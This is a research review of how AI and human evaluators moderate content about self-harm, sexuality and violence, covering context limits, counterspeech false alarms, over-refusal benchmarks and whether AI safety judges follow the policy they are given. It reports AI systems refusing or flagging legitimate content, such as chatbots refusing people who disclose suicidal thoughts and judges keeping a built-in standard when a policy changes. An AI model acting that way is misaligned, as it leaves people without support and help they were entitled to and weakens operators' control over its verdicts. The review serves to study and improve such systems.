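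As q goes from 0 to 1, accuracy changes linearly from 1 − p to p, so the best possible accuracy is the larger of the two. With p = 0.3, flagging half the replies gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, while flagging none gives 0.70. More training data or a larger model would not raise the limit of 0.70. Moving the threshold does not help either, because the false-alarm rate on this wording is q and the miss rate is 1 − q, which always add up to one.

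The limit can be almost invisible in accuracy measured over all of a platform's traffic. For example, a platform might have 10,000 posts, of which 300 are harmful. If 500 of the posts have ambiguous wording with p = 0.3, then 150 of those are harmful. An evaluator that is perfect on the other 9,500 posts and passes every ambiguous one has an accuracy of 98.5%, but it misses half of the harmful posts. If it instead flags every ambiguous post, it catches all 300 harmful posts but raises 350 false alarms, so its precision is 46%.

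These numbers are invented, and the real share of ambiguous posts will vary a lot between platforms. The limit matters most for short replies, such as a six-word comment, because longer posts, such as news articles, usually include enough context to push p close to 0 or 1.

Real examples of ordinary wording with a harmful meaning are easy to find. CyberWell (2025), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, documented "juice" and "tiny hat" as code words for Jews. In *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a Facebook picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. The text on the picture read "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning", followed by a heart (Global Freedom of Expression, *The Case of Post in Polish targeting trans people*, 2024). The user's profile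 said "I am a transphobe".

The phrase "spring cleaning" on its own refers to housework. The picture shows who the target is, and the profile removes most of the remaining doubt. The Board ruled that Meta should have removed the post because it broke the company's rules on hate speech and on suicide and self-injury. It blamed Meta's enforcement rather than its policies, because Meta had failed to act despite several signals. An evaluator that received the picture and the profile would have had a fair chance of classifying the post correctly.

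EFF quotes Rachel Griffin's claim that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible". The argument above supports the narrower claim that an evaluator cannot be perfectly accurate if it does not receive the context. The same evaluator might do much better if it received that context.

### What context costs

An operator who wants to raise the limit has to supply something beyond the wording. The main candidates differ in what they cost:

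| Context | What it can settle | Cost in privacy | Cost in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages | what "it" refers to in "do it" | the evaluator reads more private conversation, including other people's messages | small for software, large for human reviewers |
| Speaker | whether a slur is an insult or a reclaimed word | the operator stores or guesses traits such as sexuality or health | someone has to check what users claim about themselves |
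| Audience | whether a text reaches children or people in crisis | the operator tracks who reads what | moderate, since the audience changes |
| Genre | whether a threat is a line of dialogue | small | authors or editors have to label their work |
| Local slang | whether an innocent word is a code | small, if public posts suffice | large, since speakers of each dialect have to keep up with it |

Information about the speaker is probably the most troubling to collect. EFF has complained that platforms censor LGBTQ people for counterspeech and for using reclaimed terms. To avoid this reliably, a platform would need to know which users are LGBTQ, and many of those users have good reason not to disclose it.

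Handling slang mainly requires labour. In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 experts on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Besides a shortage of data, the experts' difficulties included technology companies' monopoly on user data and a lack of investment. Hiring moderators does not solve the problem if they don't know the dialect. According to MediaWell's *Executive Summary* of four case studies, companies often have moderators from a single country cover a whole region, including dialects other than their own.

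Human reviewers are still the usual way to bring in context. ECNL (2025), a European civil-society organisation, considers them vital for this but says their work is expensive, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that TikTok announced plans to lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

Asking the author is an easier way to get context. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta let people who appeal a removal say what they had meant. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* reports more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten of the people appealing used the new option. Of those, one in five said they had wanted to raise awareness, and one in three said the post was a joke. If each person appealed once, over a million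 people said they were raising awareness that month. These claims may be false, since someone who posted sincere hatred can also tick "joke". Appeals also come after a removal, so they don't help catch harmful posts that an evaluator passed.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

In March 2026, Meta announced plans to use more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They based the warning on experience and gave no test results.

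On 1 October the Board asked for public comments. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the resulting guidance will be for the whole industry. The Board asked about six things:

- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
- how to design a large system, including when to pass a case to a person
- how to let a model analyse context without bias or invented details
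- how models perform in languages with little training data, and on images, video and audio
- what to tell users, and how appeals should work
- how to test and audit the system

The third item concerns the risk that a judge told to consider the speaker's purpose will invent one, although a judge that reads only a sentence has little information. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so outsiders will depend on the Board's report for much of what it learned.

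CyberWell (2026) responded with a submission mostly about harmful posts that moderation misses. It describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, a pun on "Jews". CyberWell warns that people use humour and disclaimers to make hateful posts look harmless, and says evaluators need to check usernames, comments and audio as well as posts. It also asks for equal enforcement regardless of an account's follower count.

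EFF published its recommendations in July, before the consultation opened, and has the opposite concern. It wants software to flag and prioritise posts, people to interpret the context, and human moderators to decide appeals in which users can explain themselves. Both organisations say that context matters, but the explanation that EFF wants moderators to hear could be the disclaimer that CyberWell wants them to distrust. Moderators therefore need evidence beyond the author's own explanation or disclaimer, such as the earlier thread.

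### How the other views reply

People who favour fixed categories or written policies can answer that the limit depends on how the category is defined. If the policy bans usable instructions for self-harm, the ban applies whether a novelist, a nurse or a bully posts them, because a reader could follow them in every case. Under that policy p is either 0 or 1 for each text, and the words decide the category. Chakrabarti and colleagues took this approach by leaving authors' intentions out of their policies.

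This approach works well for instructions, but it also blocks legitimate material. A nursing textbook may contain the same details as a post on a suicide forum, and the policy bans both. Flagging the textbook is correct under the policy, so the evaluator's error rate will not reflect the harm to nursing students. The approach also works less well for encouragement. "Stop talking about it and do it" contains no instructions, and a rule strict enough to catch it by its wording would also catch the same words when they urge someone to see a doctor.

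Evaluators sometimes miss context that is in the text itself. One of Meta's classifiers removed an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved its detection of such cues. The Oversight Board reports that over 30 days in early 2023, the change sent 2,500 pieces of content to human reviewers that Meta would previously have removed. The figure does not show how many of them were harmless, but Meta needed no information about the users to send them for review.

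The other reply is to give the evaluator the whole conversation. The limit applies to whatever the evaluator receives, so p is much smaller or much larger for a judge that also sees the message before "do it". Chatbot operators already have the earlier messages, and OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include conversations in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole exchange. Whether judges use the extra text well needs testing. Some ambiguity would remain even if they used it perfectly, since a novelist researching a character and a person in danger can send a chatbot the same ten messages.

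## How well evaluators tell discussion of harm from encouragement

Counterspeech often repeats the claim it rejects, so it is a fair test of whether an evaluator relies on more than vocabulary. Gligorić and colleagues tested language models on counterspeech replies and the posts they answered. The models had to decide whether each text used problematic language or only mentioned it and, in a separate task closer to what a moderation system does, whether the text was hate speech or misinformation. All the replies were harmless, so every flag on a reply was a false alarm.

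GPT-4, the best of the language models tested, mistook 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation for uses of harmful statements rather than mentions of them. On the moderation task, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Older hate speech classifiers did worse. Perspective, using its toxicity score, flagged 20% of the replies to hate, and a classifier trained on the ToxiGen dataset flagged 24%.

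The two mistakes often occurred together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had taken for uses, but only 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Some replies may simply have been hard to read, which would cause both errors, so the researchers also tested whether explaining the distinction helped. They added a definition and an instruction that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, or a few worked examples, or both together with a request to reason step by step. These are GPT-4's results on the moderation task:

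| Added to the prompt | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Hateful posts caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | False posts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.9% | 80.0% | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Definition and instruction | 5.4% | 79.8% | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Examples | 5.0% | 79.8% | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.6% | 77.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% |

The full prompt removed more than four-fifths of the false alarms on replies to hate, which is strong evidence that the confusion had caused many of them. It wrongly flagged about 7 fewer of every 100 replies, but missed about 2 more of every 100 hateful posts. On a platform with more than three hateful posts for each reply to hate, the prompt would add more misses than it removed false alarms. That ratio is rough, because the percentages are consistent with a set of only about 90 replies to hate, and the initial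 false-alarm rate has a margin of 5 percentage points either way.

HateCheck, a test set that Röttger and other researchers published in 2021, contains short invented examples of the same problem. Some quote a hateful statement to denounce it, and others refer to it without quoting it. The classifiers of the time, including Perspective, flagged most of these examples as hateful. There seem to be no separate published scores for 2026 models on these examples, so HateCheck doesn't show how much of the problem remains.

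### Wording and intent in newer models

In the most direct recent test, *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four language models separate questions about the same texts. One was whether sensitive expressions were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, ignoring mild or incidental words. Another was whether the text's author personally expressed, endorsed or encouraged harmful behaviour. A news report that quotes a threat several times could count as unsafe on the first question but should count as safe on the second.

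The texts came from four existing datasets that had no labels for intent, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate each text from 0 to 10 on six features and calculated the labels from the ratings. A text counted as harmful in intent if it scored above 3 for both harmful themes and support, and its support score exceeded its score for neutrality or criticism by more than 2. For example, a post that describes bullying in order to condemn it might score 7 for theme, 0 for support and 8 for criticism, and so be labelled safe. The bully's own message would be labelled harmful if it scored, say, 7 for theme, 9 for support and 0 for criticism.

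On the wording question, all four models raised many more false alarms than they missed cases in the two datasets for which the researchers plotted the errors. They often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. On the intent question, the main problem in some datasets was the opposite. This is the share of texts with harmful intent that each model caught:

| Dataset | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
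|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (comments) | 33% | 25% | 62% | 52% |
| X-Sensitive (tweets) | 38% | 30% | 67% | 67% |
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 90% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| ToxicChat (chatbot queries) | 73% | 16% | 72% | 87% |

The two smaller models caught more on X-Sensitive largely because they flagged more texts overall. Llama classified 75% of the texts in that dataset correctly, and GPT-5.2 classified 92% correctly.

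These low figures may exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.2's results on X-Sensitive imply that at most 13% of the texts had harmful intent, so a modest number of harmless texts mislabelled as harmful would lower its recall a lot. When five people checked 200 examples, any two agreed on intent 71% of the time on average, and the majority agreed with the calculated labels on 84%. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

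The intent question is also limited for self-harm because it covers both people who express a wish to harm themselves and people who urge others to self-harm. A model could answer it correctly every time and still give the same verdict on a plea for help and an incitement.

### Self-harm: coping, prevention and distress

Research on news coverage gives a reason to distinguish between kinds of text about suicide. Suicides tend to rise after reports of a celebrity's suicide, an association known as the Werther effect. Stories about people who coped with a crisis may have a protective effect, known as the Papageno effect. A filter that removed everything about suicide would also remove these potentially protective stories.

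Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, trained classifiers on 3,202 English tweets to tell such content apart. One of their models used only word frequencies. Another was BERT, an early language model that takes account of how words relate to each other in a sentence. These are the F1 scores for the five relevant categories:

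| Category | Word frequencies | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts and attempts | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Coping and recovery | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Awareness of the problem | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Prevention | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Reports of suicides | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Counting words was almost enough to identify prevention tweets, which often contain "hotline" or "lifeline". It worked much less well for coping tweets, which describe suicidal thoughts in the same words as tweets by people still in crisis. BERT was better at these, but in a further check it labelled 17 of 110 coping tweets as suicidal, and the researchers considered 12 of those clear errors. It made the same mistake with a widely shared story of someone who came through a long suicidal crisis, got a degree and found a job.

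People also find this distinction hard. A second human coder agreed with BERT's label on 6 of those 17 tweets. But the study had no category for encouragement, so it provides little evidence about the texts a platform most wants to remove.

In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* (Park, Baik and colleagues, 2026), medical experts sorted 452 Korean posts into five levels. The top level covered content that encourages or assists suicide, which is illegal in South Korea. Below it were harmful content, content that might harm some readers, harmless or preventive content, and posts unrelated to suicide. The experts also saw earlier posts and details such as the user's self-description.

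GPT-4 had the best F1 scores, 0.66 for the illegal level and 0.77 for separating the top two levels from the rest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do considerably better. The illegal level also includes offers to sell drugs for suicide, which an evaluator might recognise without judging anyone's stance.

GPT-3.5 did better with more detailed definitions. With only the names of the five levels, it had an F1 of 0.38 for separating the top two levels from the rest. With full descriptions of the levels and their subcategories, it reached 0.59 and caught 87% of the harmful posts. Those last two figures imply that only about 45% of its flags were correct. The researchers accepted this because they considered a missed harmful post worse than a false alarm and intended a human moderator to review the flags. A platform that removed posts automatically would need much better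 precision.

Translation lost some of the meaning that the posts expressed in slang. When the researchers had GPT-4 translate the posts into English, the share of illegal posts it caught without being given examples fell from 62% to 32%. One translation turned a slang term for a form of self-harm into "blood donation".

Evaluators can also mistake concern for abuse. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus whether YouTube comments contained cyberbullying or other harmful language. Gemini often flagged comments that expressed worry about someone through phrases such as "please take care of yourself". GPT-4.1 flagged some comments that supported a person's recovery. The prompt did not define harm, so a more precise policy might have prevented some of these mistakes. The examples come from a manual review of errors, which does not show how many supportive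 comments the models flagged.

Evaluators may miss suicidal thoughts that a person discloses without the usual words. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 1,308 cases built from psychological theories of suicidal thinking and real-world scenarios, and found that the models struggled badly to recognise implicit suicidal thoughts. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports the reverse problem in text that teenagers typed on their phones. Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o mini did not reliably separate suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety, so the researchers added eight labelled examples before using it on their main data.

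Chatbots sometimes treat a disclosure of suicidal thoughts as a dangerous request. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines how eight language models respond to such disclosures. Using data unrelated to suicide, the researchers identified patterns of activity inside the models that were linked to refusal. These patterns contributed to refusals of people who were looking for support. Suppressing them made the models refuse less, but also made them less likely to acknowledge the risk of suicide explicitly. This is only indirect evidence about judges, which label disclosures rather than answer them, but many judges are built on general chat models and might react to the topic in a similar way.

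### Sexual content: health, identity and abuse

The closest test for sexual and reproductive health is a small one on pregnancy. *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) collected 336 TikTok videos by searching for 56 questions that clinicians considered realistic, and gave three moderation models the questions with the video transcripts. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 3.57% of these inputs, while Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none. When the input also included a language model's answer, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.2%, mostly as "specialised advice", a category the researchers considered too vague for medical conversations.

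One of the questions OpenAI's model flagged was "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?", which it classified as violence, so even here the reported mistake involved a violent word rather than a sexual one. Questions about pregnancy are probably easier to classify than a lesson on contraception or a leaflet about sexually transmitted infections, because they contain much less sexual vocabulary. The test also had no sexual content that the models should have flagged, so a model that flagged nothing would have had a perfect score.

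Evidence on LGBTQ topics is mostly qualitative. For *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants discussed a hypothetical system that removes "sexually explicit" images from social media. They worried that such systems associate queerness with sexual deviancy, and that creators learn to censor themselves because they cannot see why their posts disappear. They considered defining "sexually explicit" the most important stage, and asked whose norms the definition would encode. If the definition treats two men kissing as more explicit than a man and a woman kissing, an evaluator can follow it perfectly and still be unfair. Testing for this requires matched texts that differ only in the people they describe.

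There seem to be no comparable tests for accounts of sexual abuse or for sexual scenes in fiction. The gap is especially serious for abuse accounts. Under OpenAI's definition, sexual content is meant to arouse, so a survivor's description of abuse should not count. But it may share much of its vocabulary with content that does count, and if the survivor was a child at the time, an evaluator might assign it to the most serious sexual category. A filter that makes this mistake could block someone from reporting a crime.

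### Violence: news, fiction and quoted threats

There is even less evidence on violence. One difficulty is that OpenAI's current definition covers news and history as well as threats, so testing whether an evaluator can tell threats from news and history requires a policy that treats them differently.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled as sensitive but most human annotators judged safe. The posts included film stills labelled as graphic, body art that resembled self-harm, and pop album covers with no sexual intent. These mistakes involve images, but a violent scene in a novel poses the same problem in text. The researchers chose only posts on which Bluesky and the annotators disagreed, so the sample cannot show how often fiction is mislabelled.

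The nearest evidence on quoted threats is about quoted hate. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of replies to hate that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that did not. For misinformation, the rates were 25% and 10%. Quotation marks tell a careful reader that the words belong to someone else, but people also tend to quote more severe language word for word. The 29% is consistent with just 2 replies out of 7, so the difference for hate could easily be chance. The result for misinformation is firmer, though still based on few quotations.

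An evaluator that passes news and history may also miss violence it should flag. In an additional test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a recall of only 0.35 for graphic violence in OpenAI's 2022 dataset, meaning it missed about two-thirds of such content. A low false-alarm rate on war reporting would be little evidence that such a model can tell acceptable text from text it should flag.

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

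XSTest, a test set by Röttger and other researchers, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that it pairs safe requests containing alarming words, such as one about killing a computer process, with unsafe requests. A system that reacts to such words alone will get one request in each pair wrong.

XSTest was designed to test whether chatbots refuse too much. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses it this way, reporting the share of the 250 safe requests that a chatbot refuses. The paper uses a guard model called WildGuard to identify refusals, so WildGuard's mistakes also affect the result. Other researchers use XSTest to test guard models themselves, on either the requests or chatbots' answers to them.

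Recent guard models do very well on the requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports F1 scores of 96.0 for AprielGuard and 97.6 for ARBITER, with precision of 97.0% and 99.2% respectively. If the researchers used all 450 requests, these figures imply false-alarm rates of about 2% and less than 1%. The paper's own model, LR-Guard, had a lower false-alarm rate than ARBITER.

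Scores on the answers are slightly lower. The figure for gpt-oss-safeguard comes from *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) and the others from *RealGuard* (2026):

| Evaluator | F1 on XSTest answers |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 93.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters, strict mode | 92.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 89.0 |

These results show that guard models no longer just react to alarming words, at least in short requests that researchers have used for years. But XSTest is easier than it looks. In the example about the computer process, the object of the verb settles what "kill" means, so the evaluator does not have to work out who is speaking or whether they approve. When someone quotes an incitement to self-harm in order to report it, the words have their ordinary, harmful meaning, and only the rest of the text shows that the writer objects. High scores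 on XSTest are therefore consistent with the poor results on intent.

### Why models learn the vocabulary

Developers often gather training data by searching for keywords, because random samples contain too few harmful posts. Gligorić and colleagues argue that the people who collect and label such data may not consider texts that only mention harmful language. Some of these texts are then labeled harmful, and the model learns to connect the label with the words.

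Suppose a developer searches for self-harm vocabulary and collects 1,000 posts, of which annotators label 700 harmful. The developer adds 1,000 random posts, of which 10 are harmful. A model that flags exactly the posts that contain a search term catches 700 of the 710 harmful posts. Its precision is 0.70, its recall is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.82. The model gets these respectable-looking scores by matching search terms alone, so it would also flag every prevention leaflet that contains one.

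A test set that contrasts self-harm posts only with posts on unrelated topics cannot show whether an evaluator tells discussion of self-harm from encouragement. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses 200 self-harm posts from the dataset by Antypas and colleagues and 200 posts that belong to no sensitive category, such as one praising a performance in a game. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to study where language models represent self-harm internally, but an evaluator could score highly on such data by recognising the topic, without being able to tell prevention from encouragement.

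GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of counterspeech replies that defended Jews but only 1.2% of those that defended women, which suggests that it reacted to some group names more than others. The replies to misinformation that it got wrong often contained terms such as "mRNA" and "vaccine". It made fewer mistakes when the reply rejected a claim in strong terms, such as "fake" or "lying".

Evaluators that rely on vocabulary also miss harmful text. In one example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), the language model OLMo-2-7B passed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. In another, a model flagged a harmless statement someone had made about themselves. Changing the threshold cannot correct both kinds of error, so the model needs to learn a different distinction.

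### Contrasting examples

One remedy is to show the model pairs of texts that use similar words but deserve different labels, such as a post that urges self-harm and one that quotes it with disapproval. The model cannot label both correctly by recognising the topic alone. In the experiment by Gligorić and colleagues, examples alone reduced GPT-4's false alarms on replies to hate from 8.9% to 5.0%, and the model still caught almost as many hateful posts.

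Badly chosen examples can make a model flag more posts that human annotators would not. Majumdar and colleagues gave models past moderation decisions from Bluesky as examples and tested them on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of the posts when given typical examples of each label, and 55% when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the post being judged. Llama 4's rate rose from 23% to 49%. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout, so bad examples may affect strong models much less.

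The surplus of violations in those prompts probably explains part of the increase. If a harmless post about recovery appears next to several similar posts that broke the rules, the similarity suggests that the new post breaks them too. A developer who selects examples by similarity should therefore look for the nearest harmless cases as well as the nearest harmful ones.

### Asking about stance directly

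Developers can also replace a broad question such as "Is this self-harm content?" with separate questions about what the writer is doing. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains detailed instructions of this kind for labelling conversations with chatbots. One label applies only when the chatbot explicitly discourages the user from self-harm. It excludes discussion of other people's self-harm and figures of speech such as "I died laughing". It also distinguishes a poem addressed to the user from one the chatbot drafted for the user to send to someone else.

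That level of detail is useful because it specifies whose act and whose stance matter. GPT-3.5's results improved with the full Korean category descriptions, which supports the general approach. In the same experiment, however, adding only short descriptions to the category names raised F1 slightly but lowered recall, the share of harmful posts caught, from 66% to 58%. Adding the subcategories as well raised recall well above 66%.

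Evaluators can also miss encouragement when the question is clear. Zhang and colleagues asked directly whether the author endorsed or encouraged harm, and GPT-5.2 still caught only about a third of the cases in two of the four datasets. Step-by-step reasoning might help, as it did with counterspeech, but it takes more computation. That is a reason to ask these questions only about texts that a less computationally demanding evaluator has already flagged, as OpenAI does with its reasoning model for self-harm.

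### Reading more of the conversation

Some developers of mental health chatbots check messages for risk in two stages. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads each new message together with all the earlier ones. If it flags a possible risk, a slower model reasons about whether the risk is real. This second model is supposed to let through metaphors, exaggeration and reflections on past events that show no current danger.

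*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a similar second stage in Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support. A model designed to miss as little as possible flags messages, and a language model then checks them for false alarms. However, the classifier sees only the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies, which keeps the safety system independent of the chatbot. If the chatbot asks whether the user is thinking about suicide and the user answers "yes, most nights", the classifier sees only the answer, which could equally be about insomnia.

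Annotators who provide gold labels also need the context. They judged some Bluesky replies safe without seeing the posts being answered, and Bluesky's label may have been right in some of those cases. If an evaluator sees the whole thread but the annotators saw only the reply, researchers may count the evaluator's correct answers as mistakes.

### A test that would settle the question

Most of these studies test one part of the problem. The counterspeech experiment has matched texts but old models and no self-harm, sexual content or violence. XSTest has recent scores but mostly tests the meaning of words. The Korean dataset has expert labels and context, but its posts are not matched, so a model can sometimes use differences in topic. A better test would use pairs of texts on the same topic with opposite stances, label them with their context, and run current evaluators on them. The pairs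 might look like this:

| Category | Should pass | Should be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A student reports a message that urged a classmate to self-harm, and quotes it. | The original message, sent to the classmate. |
| Sexual content | A health leaflet explains a sexual act and its risks. | An advert for sexual services describes the same act. |
| Violence | A court report quotes a threat. | The same threat, sent to the victim. |

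An evaluator should get credit only when it labels both texts in a pair correctly. An evaluator that recognises only the topic would give both texts the same label, so it would get half the texts right but none of the pairs. For self-harm, each pair also needs a third text, a disclosure by someone in distress. This text needs its own label because neither passing it nor flagging it for removal is the right response.

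Researchers should score each text both with and without its context. If the evaluator is no more accurate with the context, it is not using that context. The test also needs more texts than the counterspeech experiment. With 90 harmless texts and a false-alarm rate of 9%, the margin of error is about ±6 percentage points. With 1,000 harmless texts per category and a rate of 5%, it is about ±1.4 points, which is precise enough to tell whether a new model or prompt has made a real difference.

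## Whether a judge applies the policy it is given

The main attraction of a language model judge is that an operator can change its verdicts by editing its policy. High accuracy on a standard test does not show that the judge follows its policy. The policies in such tests mostly resemble what language models learned about safety in training, so a judge that ignored its prompt could still score well. A better check is to change the policy and see which verdicts change. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) did this with 13 judges in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, and most of the judges largely kept applying a built-in standard of what is unsafe.

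### Two steps in a verdict

The researchers model a verdict as two steps. The judge first estimates which category a text belongs to, if any, and how severe it is. It then maps that estimate to "safe" or "unsafe" under the stated policy. For judge j, text x and policy s:

f_j(x | s) = g_j(h_j(x), s)

Here h_j is the estimate and g_j is the mapping. The base policy in the study covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It allows neutral information on most of these subjects and bans the rest. One changed policy makes all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. A stricter one bans any mention of the five categories, and an absurd one bans only ball sports. The table applies all four by hand to some invented texts:

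| Text | Category and severity | Base | Swapped | Any mention | Ball sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to self-harm | self-harm, high | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Advice on preventing suicide | self-harm, low | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Leaflet on contraception | sexual content, low | safe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Erotic story | sexual content, high | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
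| Report of a football match | none | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |

A judge may get the category wrong because it doesn't recognize a slang word. It may also interpret the text correctly but still call encouragement to self-harm unsafe under the swapped policy, because it learned in training that such text is always unsafe.

*Context-sensitivity* is the share of verdicts that flip when the prompt also explains something in the text. With N texts and an explanation c_i for each:

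Sens_j = (1/N) × Σ 1{f_j(x_i + c_i | s) ≠ f_j(x_i | s)}

*Steerability* is the share of verdicts that flip when policy s′ replaces policy s:

Steer_j = (1/N) × Σ 1{f_j(x_i | s′) ≠ f_j(x_i | s)}

The term 1{…} equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. The ideal steerability is the share of texts whose right answer changes under the new policy, rather than 1. If the right answer changes for 150 of 1,000 texts, a perfect judge scores 0.15. But a judge that flipped 150 verdicts at random would also score 0.15, and about 128 of those flips would be on texts whose right answer had not changed. Steerability therefore means little without accuracy, which the researchers also report.

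### What happened when the policy changed

The main test set has 779 chatbot requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. A smaller set has 194 English requests that mention slang or events from after July 2024, close to the training cutoff of many of the judges. Professional annotators labelled the category and severity of every text, so the researchers could work out the right answer under each policy. They also used 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public test of whether chatbots comply with unsafe requests.

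Ten of the judges were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other three were Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. They were prompted to give a verdict without explaining it.

Removing the base policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. This alone does not show that judges fail to apply the policy they are given, because the base policy is similar to those of the large AI developers, and a judge that had learned similar rules in training would not need it in the prompt.

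On the multilingual set, judges altered only about 5% of their verdicts on average when the policies changed, although following the changed policies would have meant altering over 15%.

The judges had much less trouble with the ball-sports policy. On 240 texts about sports and other harmless subjects, most were right more than 95% of the time, though Llama Guard and Nemotron did significantly worse. The researchers then applied the same policy to the multilingual set, which has no ball sports in it, so every text should have passed. Most judges did well on this set too, but the Claude models, Nemotron and Cohere's small Tiny Aya model wrongly flagged at least 15% of the texts.

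Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the base policy, so an operator cannot use an ordinary accuracy ranking to find a steerable judge.

### Explaining new slang

The same judges did use new information about the texts. Explaining the recent slang and events in the English set raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. With the explanations, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A performed about as well as GPT-5.2. Explanations of other texts made little difference, which suggests the judges were not just reacting to a longer prompt.

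On the multilingual set, explaining regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges had already learned them. Judges changed more verdicts on texts with words that are rare in web data. This fits the researchers' view that a judge updates its reading of a text when it has learned little about the subject. An operator can easily add a glossary of new slang to a prompt, but it only helps with words the model has not learned.

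### Learned boundaries or misread texts

Steerability may have been low because the judges misread the texts, could not follow unfamiliar rules, or had learned a boundary between safe and unsafe that the prompt barely moved. The ball-sports result is evidence against a general inability to follow rules. Sensitivity to the prompt's wording is not a good explanation either, since three rewordings of the base prompt left most judges' accuracy about the same.

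To test whether the judges were relying on a learned boundary, the researchers removed every mention of safety from the prompt and asked the judges to sort texts into categories "1" and "2" under the same rules. Steerability on the multilingual set more than doubled, although it still fell short of the ideal. This suggests that the problem was not that the judges misunderstood the texts, since renaming the answers should not have fixed that.

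The accuracy figures are more mixed. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on safe texts and the accuracy on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%. Each cell shows the result with the safety labels, then with the numbers:

| Test | Base | Swapped | Any mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, requests only | 67.2 → 68.1 | 57.5 → 68.1 | 54.1 → 55.9 |
| Multilingual, with answers | 72.6 → 70.8 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 68.4 → 49.4 |
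| New slang, requests only | 66.4 → 67.5 | 62.5 → 64.3 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| New slang, with answers | 65.7 → 63.8 | 66.8 → 69.0 | 62.1 → 69.4 |

The best evidence for a learned boundary comes from the swapped policy on multilingual requests. With numbers as labels, the judges applied it as accurately as they applied the base policy. But when they judged chatbots' answers in the same languages under the any-mention policy with numbers, they did no better than chance. They must have flipped many verdicts that should have stayed the same. An operator who wants to try numbered labels should therefore check accuracy as well as count flips.

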